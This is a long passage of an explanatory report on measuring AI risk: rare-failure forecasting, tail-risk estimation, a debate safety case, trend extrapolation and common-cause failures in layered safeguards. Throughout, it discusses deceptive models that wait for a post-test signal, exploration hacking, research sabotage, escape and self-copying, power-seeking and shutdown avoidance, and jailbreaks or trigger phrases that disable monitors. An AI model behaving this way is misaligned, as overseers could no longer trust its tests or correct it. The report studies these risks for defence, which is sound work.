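Here ψ(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds. Every tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the riskiest query's probability by the same proportion. If the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10^−6 and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10^−4, the exponent has shrunk by a third. The forecast for 10,000 queries is then 10^−2.67, or about 0.2%, and for 100,000 it is 10^−1.78, or about 1.7%.

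#### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, along with their base models. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, another model wrote 100,000 queries asking how to make it. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model.

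On average the forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the scores instead of the top ten, was wrong by 2.4 orders, a factor of about 250. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000. Since the average error was still 1.7 orders, some of the other forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

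In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. But with 100 to 500 answers per query, they could hardly detect probabilities below a few in a thousand, which left much less room for large errors.

The researchers also tested for behaviour that no user had asked for, by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 system prompts (instructions a company writes to set up a model for its own use) and multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that option were wrong by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when the probability had stayed below one half throughout the test, which is when a developer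 would most want a forecast.

Small risks also add up over many queries. For the dangerous substances, forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer, based on 1,000 queries, were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

#### How far the line can be extended

The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the tests, all put to the same model, so they give no evidence about larger models. Jones and colleagues expect longer forecasts to work too, since reaching billions of queries means extending the line only a little further on a logarithmic scale. This seems optimistic for a line fitted to ten points. In the example above, the exponent shrank to two thirds of its size with each tenfold increase in queries. Extending that line from 1,000 queries to a billion gives a highest probability of 45%. If the exponent actually shrank to 80% of its size each time, the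 highest probability would be 9%. Extreme-value theory also describes only what happens far enough into the tail, and a small test may not get that far.

Angell and colleagues have since combined the two methods, using importance sampling to measure the risk of each tested query and extreme-value theory to predict the risk of untested ones. The combined method no longer relies on one fixed sentence, but the tested queries must still resemble the untested ones.

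### Estimates from the network's structure

The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding any input that causes one. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) gives an example. Suppose a model's action is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all active at once, and each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40. Nobody could find such an input by sampling, but each feature is active often enough for researchers to observe it easily.

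Such estimates are possible even when searching is hopeless. For example, if a model outputs a 256-bit hash of its input, no known search could find an input that gives a chosen hash. But Wu and Hilton point out that it is easy to estimate the probability as one in 2^256 by treating the output as random. The hash collision that Christiano thought no red team could produce poses a similar search problem.

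The weak point is the assumption that the features activate independently. If one unusual kind of request activates all 20 features, and one input in a million is such a request, the probability of a catastrophe is at least 10^−6. The 10^−40 estimate would then be too low by at least 34 orders of magnitude.

#### Recombining internal states

Wu and Hilton tested a simple method of this kind on their three transformers. For about 65,000 inputs, they recorded the model's internal state just before it chooses a token and split each state into two parts. They then combined every first part with every second part, giving about 4.3 billion artificial states, and counted how many would produce the target token. The method works if the two parts are independent.

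The table shows the factor by which each method's estimates typically differed from the true probability, calculated from the average squared errors that Wu and Hilton report on a logarithmic scale.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Recombining internal states | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, each position separately | 4 | 6 | 7 |
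| Importance sampling, whole inputs | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Importance sampling performed best. With more samples, the recombination method's accuracy levelled off below that of importance sampling, which suggests that the independence assumption was at fault. The figures also overstate how accurate every method would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton rescaled the estimates using the true probabilities before scoring them, and a developer who needed an estimate wouldn't have those probabilities.

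Parulekar and Liu dropped the rescaling and added their own method, which ranks internal states by how close they come to producing the target, discards the worst, replaces them with varied copies of the rest, and repeats. If it keeps a tenth of the states each round and the target appears after six rounds, the estimated probability is one in a million. Estimates from recombination were systematically too high. The new method's estimates were centred closer to the truth but were more scattered, and some were far too low because the method assumed the wrong shape for the distribution of internal states.

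The best method depended on how heavily Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates. When they penalised underestimates and overestimates equally, the new method did best on two of the models and roughly tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more, recombination did best because it tended to overestimate. A developer worried about catastrophes has good reason to prefer the second scoring rule, though a method that always overestimates will also raise false alarms.

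#### The 2026 result

In 2024, the Alignment Research Center conceded that its approach hadn't yet beaten importance sampling. In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues reported in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that they had clearly beaten ordinary sampling in a much simpler setting. The networks were MLPs, which are plain neural networks made of weighted sums and simple functions such as relu. Their weights were random, and their inputs were drawn from a bell curve.

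The algorithm estimates the distribution of values at each layer of the network without running any inputs through it. It describes the distribution at one layer by the values' averages, how they vary together, and further quantities called cumulants, which measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. From this description and the weights, it calculates an approximate description of the next layer, and it repeats this until it reaches the output. Formal verification can also calculate interval bounds layer by layer, but those bounds hold for every input, while this algorithm produces an estimate that could be wrong.

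For rare events, Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output of networks with four hidden layers, each 256 neurons wide, would exceed a high threshold. Their algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than one in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error was below 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, or about two in a million, and it beat all the alternatives they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

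This is good evidence that analysing a network can reveal rare events that sampling would miss, but the networks were untrained. The accuracy guarantees apply only to random weights, and training creates structure that breaks independence assumptions. Greater depth is also a problem, since the most detailed versions of the algorithm did worse than sampling with eight hidden layers. The open problems Wu and colleagues list include trained networks, very deep networks and input distributions that nobody can write as a formula, and all three apply to a language model used by the public.

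They hope eventually to train models directly on such estimates. A very rare disaster may never occur during ordinary training, in which case the model can't learn to avoid it. If developers could calculate the probability of the disaster from the weights, they could adjust the weights to reduce it. In a first test, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a tiny network to imitate another. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

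### Where the estimates break

#### Different inputs in use

Each of these estimates applies to a particular distribution of inputs. Suppose a model always fails on one type of input, which makes up one in 10 million test inputs but one in 1,000 inputs in deployment. Even a perfect estimate from the test distribution would be 10,000 times too low for deployment. Kaur makes the general point that finding no failures in a test on one distribution puts no limit on the failure rate under another, unless something links the two.

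Even a fairly weak link of this kind can be useful. If developers can show that no input is more than a million times as common in use as in the test distribution, the failure rate in use is at most a million times the estimate. An estimate of 10^−12 would then guarantee a rate of at most one in a million, which is one reason to estimate accurately even probabilities that seem too small to matter. But the link is hard to establish when attackers choose the inputs, and it can be hard even with friendly users. Angell and colleagues found that innocently rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

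#### A model that waits for a signal

If a model misbehaves only after a signal that testing is over, and no test input contains that signal, plain sampling will find no failures. Importance sampling will also miss them unless its search finds the signal. The scores that Jones and colleagues use wouldn't reveal the problem either, because such a model need not come closer to failing on ordinary queries. Measured failure rates will also be too low if the model recognises tests.

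The Alignment Research Center designed its approach partly to detect deceptive models. A deceptive model will occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity, so its probability of causing a catastrophe should be higher than that of an honest model, which would cause one only by accident. The estimate needn't be precise. If the probability were 10^−12 for a deceptive model and 10^−40 for an honest one, a method that was wrong by a factor of a million could still tell them apart.

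For this to work, the input distribution has to give nonzero probability to everything the model might encounter in use, including the signal, and Wu and Hilton suggest making it wide enough to do so. The method also has to work on a trained model whose dangerous behaviour depends on many simultaneously active features, which is where current methods are least reliable. If only something as hard to fake as a hash collision triggers that behaviour, the model may make mistakes so rarely that the difference disappears.

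#### A harm detector that makes mistakes

Each method also needs a way to recognise harm, usually another model. Suppose a model gives one harmful answer in a million and the detector wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. A billion answers will then include about 1,000 harmful ones and about 100,000 harmless ones that are flagged, so the estimated rate will be about 100 times too high. If the developers then removed every harmful answer, the estimate would fall by only about 1%. Better sampling wouldn't help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of how often the detector flags an answer.

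This matters for the finding that Llama-3.1-8B eventually gave a harmful answer to 74.0% of requests, because Angell and colleagues relied on an automatic judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 on average would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless answers. The much lower figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge's false-alarm rate is usually lower than that, at least on Olmo's answers. People can remove false alarms by checking the answers that a detector flags, but this won't reveal kinds of harm that the detector always misses.

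The Alignment Research Center says it doesn't yet know how to build a detector that has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe but almost never goes off when a useful model is running. It hopes an imperfect detector might be enough, because a system that is very good at hiding its tampering might still get caught once in a trillion attempts, and a sufficiently sensitive estimate could pick that up. But the detector's false alarms would have to be rarer than one in a trillion, so it could flag only behaviour that a model would practically never produce by accident.

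## Checking individual claims and whether they hold in larger systems

Nobody can test a claim as broad as "this system is safe" directly, so researchers split it into smaller claims that they can prove, measure or refute. One of these might be that a model fails once in a million uses. To conclude that the model is safe from even a very good estimate of that rate, developers also have to show that the harm detector behind the estimate works, that people will use the model much as the testers did, and that one failure in a million is rare enough.

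*Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) argues that this also lets many people work on the parts at once and try several solutions to each. Pfau, who works on AISI's alignment team, places the approach between ordinary testing and full verification because it combines theorems about a training method with measurements of whether a real model meets the theorems' assumptions.

The list of smaller claims also has to be complete. A list that covered only Waymo's driving software, for example, would have missed the remote assistant's error in January. Whoever splits a claim therefore has to argue separately that the smaller claims together are enough to establish the original one.

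### A safety case built on debate

Buhl and colleagues wrote their 2025 sketch for a hypothetical AI agent that is somewhat better than people at AI research and works in the isolated datacentre described earlier. Developers have trained it by debate, and they want to show that it won't sabotage the research, for example by faking results. The argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither debater could gain much by changing its strategy.
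2. At any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

For each claim, Buhl and colleagues list the evidence that would support it and the facts that would defeat it. Where they have no evidence, they leave the box in their diagram blank.

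#### Has training reached the equilibrium?

Developers would need a proof that debaters of a realistic size can play the equilibrium strategies, and training records that show the rewards levelling off. But rewards can level off before the debaters reach equilibrium, either because they are stuck with a poor strategy or because one of them is exploration hacking, which means deliberately avoiding a high-reward strategy so that training never reinforces it. A critic might withhold a decisive counterargument to keep people from learning of it.

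One proposed check is to hold the prover fixed and train its opponent further. If the prover's reward then drops a lot, training hadn't reached the equilibrium. If it barely drops, that is some evidence against exploration hacking, though an opponent that was also holding back would produce the same result.

Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule out exploration hacking, and call this a major gap. They think it is the main obstacle to reaching the equilibrium, but they call this view "mostly a hunch" and leave that box in their argument blank. Their evidence that training can find the equilibrium in a reasonable time comes from much simpler games, whose strategies fit in a table. Guan and Hou later tried to train models with the same kind of debate and failed, which is also discouraging.

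#### Does good play mean correct answers?

Developers use debate on questions where they can't check the agent's answers against the truth, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge consider every branch. Developers have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure, and that the procedure's answers are mostly true, even after small changes.

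Theorems about debate address the comparison, including the problem of arguments whose flaws nobody can find. Whether the full procedure reaches the truth depends partly on the human judges. Their random mistakes should average out over training, but if judges make the same mistake repeatedly, the agent will learn to exploit it. Developers could measure these repeated mistakes in trial debates on questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems. The results might not apply to questions about research strategy, and nobody has worked out how many systematic errors the procedure can tolerate.

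A dishonest debater could also use a word in different senses in different subclaims. Each subclaim would be true, but the conclusion wouldn't follow, and a judge who sees only the end of one branch wouldn't notice. Some debate protocols punish this inconsistency, but the sketch uses prover-estimator debate, which doesn't. The sketch also gives no evidence that arguments in AI research meet the stability assumption, though that gap mainly threatens the agent's usefulness.

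#### Will the error rate stay low?

During deployment, developers would continue to use debates to score every answer and action, and would retrain the agent at short intervals. To support the third claim, they would need records showing that the updates come often enough and reach every copy of the agent. A rising error rate between updates would count against the claim, as would any sign that the agent had interfered with its own retraining.

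This is the easiest of the four claims to defend, but it depends on the previous claim. If the judges consistently approve some kind of wrong answer, retraining will reinforce it, and the measured error rate will still look acceptable.

#### Are the remaining errors harmless?

Buhl and colleagues pessimistically assume that every remaining error does as much damage as the agent can manage. They then argue that sabotage would take at least Z bad actions. Before anyone uses the agent's research paper, a separately trained checker debates it several times, and the developers discard it unless it passes every time. A false paper would therefore have to fool the judges very reliably.

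Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being bad. If sabotage requires ten bad actions in the same run and the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million. But an agent that behaved perfectly in nine runs and took ten bad actions in the tenth would have the same average error rate, and its sabotage would succeed in one run out of ten. Developers therefore need to limit the number of errors in each run as well as the average error rate.

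The claim would also fail if the agent became more capable during deployment and needed fewer bad actions, or if it found a way to coordinate across runs despite the resets. Pfau describes another possibility, in which an agent could give reasonable answers every time and still steer researchers away from a promising direction that it knew about. None of its answers would be false, so the debates would not lead to a penalty. Buhl and colleagues work out the argument only for sabotaged papers, and leave malicious code and escape from the datacentre to similar arguments.

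### When one action is enough

The sketch applies only where a few errors are tolerable. If a single bad action can cause a catastrophe, Z is 1, and the agent in the example has a 63% chance of causing one in its first run. To reduce that chance to one in a million, developers would need an error rate of about one in a billion. By the rule of three, they would need about three billion error-free trials to establish that rate.

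The third claim also fails, because retraining corrects an error only after it has happened. An agent that behaved well in training only to be deployed would need just one chance to behave differently.

Buhl and colleagues suggest applying debate before the agent acts, so that it could propose many actions and take one that survived. They think this might rescue the claim that the error rate stays low, but only part of the claim that the remaining errors are harmless. They also hope that people make fewer mistakes about severe actions than about minor ones. This is plausible for an order to delete a database, which is obviously drastic, but much less so for a small flaw in security software, which could do more damage and is harder to spot.

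They are far from confident in these ideas, and say that even the low-stakes argument isn't strong with current techniques. They think that argument is most directly useful before high-stakes systems exist, when developers might let an isolated agent do the alignment research those later systems will need.

### Testing whether a claim survives scaling

Researchers usually test safety methods on small models because large ones are expensive and possibly dangerous. Developers then need to know whether the results will hold for a larger model. Barnett and Thiergart point out that company safety policies have relied on a similar assumption about capabilities. Developers test a model at intervals as they scale it up, and if it lacks certain precursor abilities, they assume they can safely continue until the next test. This assumption fails if the dangerous ability follows its precursor sooner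 than expected, or if one underlying improvement produces both together. Better algorithms or tools can also cause this, even without more computing power.

To test a trend more fairly, developers first measure several smaller models in the same way and fit a curve to the results. Before testing a larger model, they write down the curve's prediction for it, the width of the interval around that prediction, and what they will do if the result falls outside the interval. The larger model must not have influenced the choice of curve.

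Suppose developers give four models 10,000 prompts each. The smallest fails on 800, and each tenfold increase in training compute halves the number of failures, to 400, 200 and 100. The trend predicts 50 failures for a fifth model with ten times the compute of the fourth. If the only uncertainty comes from chance variation in the counts, the 95% prediction interval is about 33 to 67. The developers record this prediction, test the fifth model, and find 100 failures, so the halving has stopped. If they had skipped the test and trusted the trend for a model with 1,000 times the compute of the fourth, they would have expected 12 or 13 failures per 10,000 prompts. If the rate had stayed at 100 per 10,000, the actual number would have been eight times as high.

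They could easily have missed this if they had fitted a curve to all five results afterwards. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line through the five points accounts for 94% of the variation, which looks like a good fit. It predicts about 44 failures for a sixth model, even though the rate hasn't improved since the fourth.

The number of prompts matters too. With only 1,000 per model, the prediction would be five failures, with an interval from 0 to about 10. If a model's failure rate had stuck at 1%, its failure count would still fall inside that interval more than half the time, and the developers would wrongly conclude that the trend had held. Even when a precise prediction is correct, it supports the trend only as far as the model they tested.

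#### Do safeguards and oversight improve with scale?

Differences between successive commercial models may have causes other than size. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government press release from December 2025, reports that the time AISI needed to jailbreak models increased roughly 40-fold between model generations. This is a poor basis for predicting the next generation's resistance, because the comparison has only two points and the companies changed their safeguards along with their models. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to give models of several sizes the same safeguards and attack them with equal effort.

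Two experiments discussed earlier come closer to this. Guan and Hou used the same debate training at three model sizes and found no improvement between 1 and 8 billion parameters, but these models were too weak to play the game, so the result is little evidence about stronger ones. In Anthropic's study of automated researchers, training methods developed on a small model still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. This result is favourable, but it covers less than a tenfold increase in size.

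### A forecast that failed within months

AISI tracks the cyber abilities of leading models by measuring their time horizons. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep the results comparable.

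In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. By May, AISI had tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which "substantially exceeded" both trends.

AISI put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon would take about 23 months to reach eight hours. This estimate is rough, since Sonnet 4.5 may not have been exactly on the trend line, but by May 2026, about eight months later, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

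AISI had checked whether its February estimate depended on any one model. The estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model was left out. This range is a useful check on the fit, but it could easily be mistaken for a prediction interval. It shows how much the past trend depends on each model included, but not how far the next model might depart from that trend. AISI said that its curve was "not a future prediction", so the failure is the fault of anyone who used it as one.

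AISI's tasks were also becoming too easy to measure the models' horizons. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and without the token limit the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. It therefore couldn't tell whether the two models' results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. To test a prediction on a larger model, a developer needs tasks hard enough for that model to fail some of them.

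The choice of start date, token budget and curve shape matters as much as the data. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the research firm Lyptus estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months counting from 2019, but 5.7 months counting from 2024. When Lyptus raised the token budget from two million to ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon at a 50% success rate rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, which equals ten months of progress at the faster rate. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) note a similar problem with forecasts based on METR's horizons for coding tasks. People disagree about how sharply the curve should bend upwards as models improve, and different choices can produce vastly different predictions.

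AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into Zero Energy, its simulated company network. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as saying that the network took five months to build and "was solved the first time we used it". The misconfigured router made the network easier than AISI had intended, which partly excuses the forecast. AISI added that it had no evidence that the acceleration would slow down. After two failed extrapolations in a year, this lack of evidence is a weak reason to expect the acceleration to continue, but it is still a good reason not to schedule safety tests on the assumption of a slowdown.

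### Can tests on weaker models say anything about stronger ones?

A time horizon measures a model's capability, but many safety claims are about how the model will behave. A much more powerful model may have options that no earlier model had.

Sceptics think this makes the most important test impossible. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, divides AI development into the time before an AI could kill everyone if it chose to, and the time after. Methods that developers can test only in the first period have to work in the second. The page compares this to making a colleague mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would abuse real power. He would know that the townspeople could still stop him, so his good behaviour would be weak evidence of how he would act with an army.

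Developers could test a weaker AI by trying to convince it that it had a real chance to take over. Sceptics reply that an AI that falls for this differs from one that can tell real opportunities from fake ones. To predict the second AI's behaviour from the first's, developers need a theory of how AI minds change as they become more capable, and nobody has tested such a theory. Even a well-tested theory can fail under new conditions, as Newton's mechanics would for a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions for everything people could observe at the time, and the only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit.

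Christiano argued in 2022 that researchers can learn a lot from weaker models. They can deliberately produce reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in how its developers score it, and measure whether a remedy works. He thought there was a better than even chance that researchers could study deceptive models in the same way, if such models turn out to be a real problem. Most safety methods also depend on something researchers can check early. For example, if a method requires understanding a model's internals, researchers can check whether they understand those of today's models. They can then prefer methods that have no particular reason to stop working just when models become dangerous.

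He also described an experiment in which researchers give a series of increasingly capable models an overseer that corrects bad behaviour but that a clever enough model could disable. If the models behave well until they can disable the overseer, and then do so without any failed attempts first, the researchers have seen the dangerous change on a small scale. If stronger models get better at planning, AI supervisors built from the same models should get better at judging plans, so a sceptic has to explain why only the planning would improve. Christiano acknowledged that training with human supervisors might prevent bad behaviour only until models surpass their supervisors, and that language models may already have learned from the internet how people usually oversee AI.

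Newton's mechanics supports the critics more than it first appears to, because it fails gradually. At a tenth of the speed of light, an object's true momentum is only 0.5% more than Newton's formula gives, while at nine tenths it is 2.3 times as much. Careful tests at increasing speeds would have exposed the problem long before anyone attempted the journey. A safety method that gets slightly worse with each larger model would show similar early signs of failure, and fixing predictions in advance would be a good way to notice them.

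The sceptics' case is stronger where failure could come without a gradual decline. A model that would try to seize control only if it expected to succeed could have a perfect record until its first real opportunity. Christiano's experiment could show that some models behave this way. But if the models behaved well throughout, developers still wouldn't know whether a more capable one had recognised that the overseer was part of an experiment.

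The dispute therefore affects some parts of a safety argument much more than others. In the debate sketch, a proof about the equilibrium holds for a model of any size that meets the proof's assumptions. Human judges will probably become less accurate as debaters get better at finding the judges' blind spots, but developers can measure the change from one model to the next. Tests on weaker models are least informative about whether an agent would behave differently once it could escape its overseers.

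## Combining evidence whose weaknesses overlap

After testing the separate claims about a system, developers have to combine results that are hard to compare. A proof may hold for every input but concern only one property. A red team can report how many hours it spent without finding a failure, and a tail-risk estimate is a probability for one distribution of inputs. A safety case has to use all of these to argue for a single conclusion, and the argument can fail if one overlooked fact undermines several of them at once.

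### How the argument fits together

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how to build such an argument for AI. Developers start with a top claim, for example that a group of AI systems won't cause a catastrophe during the next year. They turn this into a list of specific outcomes that must not happen, such as a model's weights leaving the company's servers. For each outcome, they find subclaims that would together rule it out, and keep splitting these until they can support each one with evidence. They draw the result as a tree, with the top claim at the root and the evidence at the tips.

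Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments into four types, which they illustrate with reasons to believe a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant who can't walk (inability), he may be in jail (control), or he may be committed to obeying the law (trustworthiness). The owner may instead take a security firm's word that the diamond is safe (deference), which for AI means relying on the judgement of credible AI advisers. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to begin with inability arguments and move towards deference as models become more powerful.

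One calculation can use more than one type. Suppose an AI agent might try to copy itself off the company's servers, and the developers will shut down all their systems as soon as they catch an attempt. The risk is then

P(at least one attempt) × P(an attempt succeeds before the developers catch one)

Evidence of trustworthiness helps developers estimate how likely the agent is to attempt a catastrophe, and evidence of control helps them estimate how likely it is to succeed if it tries. Suppose they put the chance of any attempt at 10%. In simulations, 1% of attempts succeed, the developers catch 49%, and the other 50% fail unnoticed. Because the agent can try again after an unnoticed failure, its chance of succeeding before it gets caught is 1/(1 + 49), or 2%. The overall risk is 10% × 2%, or 0.2%, which is twice the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues give as an example of an acceptable limit.

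They warn that attempts aren't independent, because an agent that fails unnoticed may learn about the defences. They suggest giving it some practice attempts before measuring its success rate. The two probabilities are also linked. An agent that tries to escape after passing every test of its honesty is probably unusually good at deception, so developers should measure the success rate on models that have that skill. The rule that Clymer and colleagues use for claims that must both be true allows for such links:

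P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B)

When either of two arguments would be enough, the rule is

P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A given not B)] × [1 − P(B)]

If two arguments each have a 90% chance of being sound and are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one is sound. But if the first has only a 50% chance of being sound when the second is unsound, that chance falls to 95%, and the chance that both are unsound rises from 1% to 5%.

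A good safety case also records the doubts that could defeat each step, which safety engineers call defeaters. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper about reviewing safety arguments automatically, distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a supported counter-argument, while an undercutting defeater brings in further facts that challenge the argument. If developers claim that a model can't write a working computer virus, a working virus that it wrote rebuts the claim. Finding that the testers gave the model too few tokens undercuts the evidence, but the claim could still be true. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording why someone raised or dismissed each doubt, the assumptions behind it and how serious it would be, so that reviewers can check any dismissal.

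### A small case with a gap

Suppose a water company wants an AI agent to control how much chlorine goes into a town's supply for a year. Too much chlorine would poison people, and too little would let germs through. The top claim is that the agent won't make thousands of people seriously ill. The company has three pieces of evidence:

- a proof that the dose can never exceed a safe maximum, whatever the agent requests;
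- a report from a red team that spent 500 hours trying to trick the agent into cutting off the chlorine, using every known method, and failed;
- an estimate that on days when the sensor readings resemble those of the past ten years, the agent has a one in a million chance per day of setting a dangerously low dose.

| What could go wrong | Proof | Red team | Tail estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent requests far too much chlorine | Covered | | |
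| Someone uses a known trick to make it set too low a dose | | Covered | |
| It sets too low a dose on an ordinary day | | | Covered |
| **It sets too low a dose when a flood washes sewage into the reservoir** | **Not covered** | **Not covered** | **Not covered** |

In the flood, the dose is below the maximum, nobody is attacking the agent, and the readings are unlike any in the past ten years, so the company could have three excellent results and still have no evidence about this hazard.

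Because each result concerns a different danger, the company has to add the risks, not multiply them. The tail estimate comes to about 0.04% over the year. If such a flood happens once in 50 years and the agent has a one in ten chance of getting the dose wrong, the flood adds 0.2%, about five times as much. Cutting the tail estimate by a factor of a thousand would only lower the sum of those two risks from about 0.24% to 0.2%. The red team's 500 hours give a probability only if someone guesses who might attack the agent and how hard they would try.

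An alarm that closes the supply whenever the chlorine is too low would help against the flood, tricks and ordinary mistakes. It would be a second layer of protection because it could stop a failure the agent had already caused. But if the alarm and the agent use the same chlorine sensor, mud on that sensor could disable both.

### Why layers don't simply multiply

The muddy sensor would be a common-cause failure, which is the failure of several safeguards at once for the same underlying reason. Suppose three safeguards each miss 1% of failures. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one failure in a million. Now suppose that 10% of each safeguard's misses come from a shared cause that defeats all three. If q is the share of failures that each safeguard misses and b is the share of those misses due to the common cause, then

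P(all three miss) ≈ bq + ((1 − b)q)³

With q = 0.01 and b = 0.1, this is 0.001 + 0.009³, or about one in a thousand. The overlap makes the combined protection a thousand times more likely to fail, and nearly all the risk comes from the shared cause.

If the developers added a fourth safeguard with the same weakness, about one failure in a thousand would still get past all of them. They would do better to replace one of the three with a safeguard that misses 10% of failures, but for reasons unrelated to the shared cause. Although the new safeguard would miss ten times as many failures as the one it replaced, only about one failure in 9,000 would get past all three.

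By the rule of three, developers would need about three million test failures without a joint miss to show directly that all three safeguards miss only one failure in a million. Testing safeguards in pairs takes far fewer test failures. In 10,000 test failures, two independent safeguards would both miss about one, while two with the shared cause would both miss about 11. But this works only if the test failures include the shared cause in realistic proportions. An attacker who knows about the shared weakness will use it every time, so an average over all failures would greatly understate the risk.

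Clymer and colleagues list ways in which an AI agent and the models that monitor it could fail together. The monitors may make the same mistakes because they learned from similar data. A single jailbreak may corrupt the agent and disable the monitors, since they all read the same text. Someone may have trained all the models to respond to a secret phrase, or the models may all behave well until they have a good opportunity to misbehave. Developers can train the monitors on different data and measure whether their mistakes still coincide. They can also lock out users whose attempted jailbreaks fail, which makes it harder to find a jailbreak that works. Clymer and colleagues rate arguments that rely on such a list as moderately strong at best, because it's hard to know whether the list of causes is complete.

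Training can create a common cause if developers train a model to pass the checks they will later use as evidence. In 2024, Anthropic sketched three possible safety cases for models that might be capable of sabotage. In one, the developers monitor patterns inside the model that are linked to deception and harmful plans, and never use those patterns in training. Training therefore doesn't reward the model for suppressing them, so the monitoring stays an independent check on the rest of the safety work.

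### Training methods that could fail together

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked how far different methods of aligning AI share the same weaknesses. They ran no experiments. They chose seven methods and seven conditions in which a method might fail, and judged from published research and their own reasoning which conditions threaten which methods. The conditions were:

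- the method costs more, in money or performance, than developers are willing to pay;
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps;
- models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned;
- AI systems collude with one another;
- narrow training, such as on insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely;
- judging a piece of work isn't much easier than doing it;
- good behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

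Three methods are the easiest to add to today's models: training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. They share almost all of their weaknesses, so a developer who used all three would have much less protection than the number of methods suggests. Dangerous generalisation from training threatens six of the seven methods. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals, but Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future.

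Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity in a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters them. They judge that only dangerous generalisation threatens both methods. Under most of the other conditions, only one of the two would still work, so the pair has few gaps but little redundancy. Nobody knows yet whether the two methods are compatible. Dung and Mai count debate as resistant to early deception because of theorems showing that honest strategies succeed, but those theorems rest on assumptions that may fail in training. For example, the debate safety-case sketch can't rule out exploration hacking.

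The study can't supply a value for b in the formula above, because a table of yes-or-no judgements doesn't show how often two methods would fail together. Both may be vulnerable to deception yet fail on different models. Dung and Mai also call their analysis exploratory, and they left out tests and monitoring. Still, the study gives developers a good reason not to assume independence, and it supports the same advice as the arithmetic, that a less reliable method can be worth more than a more reliable one if its weaknesses are different.

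### Anthropic's bumpers

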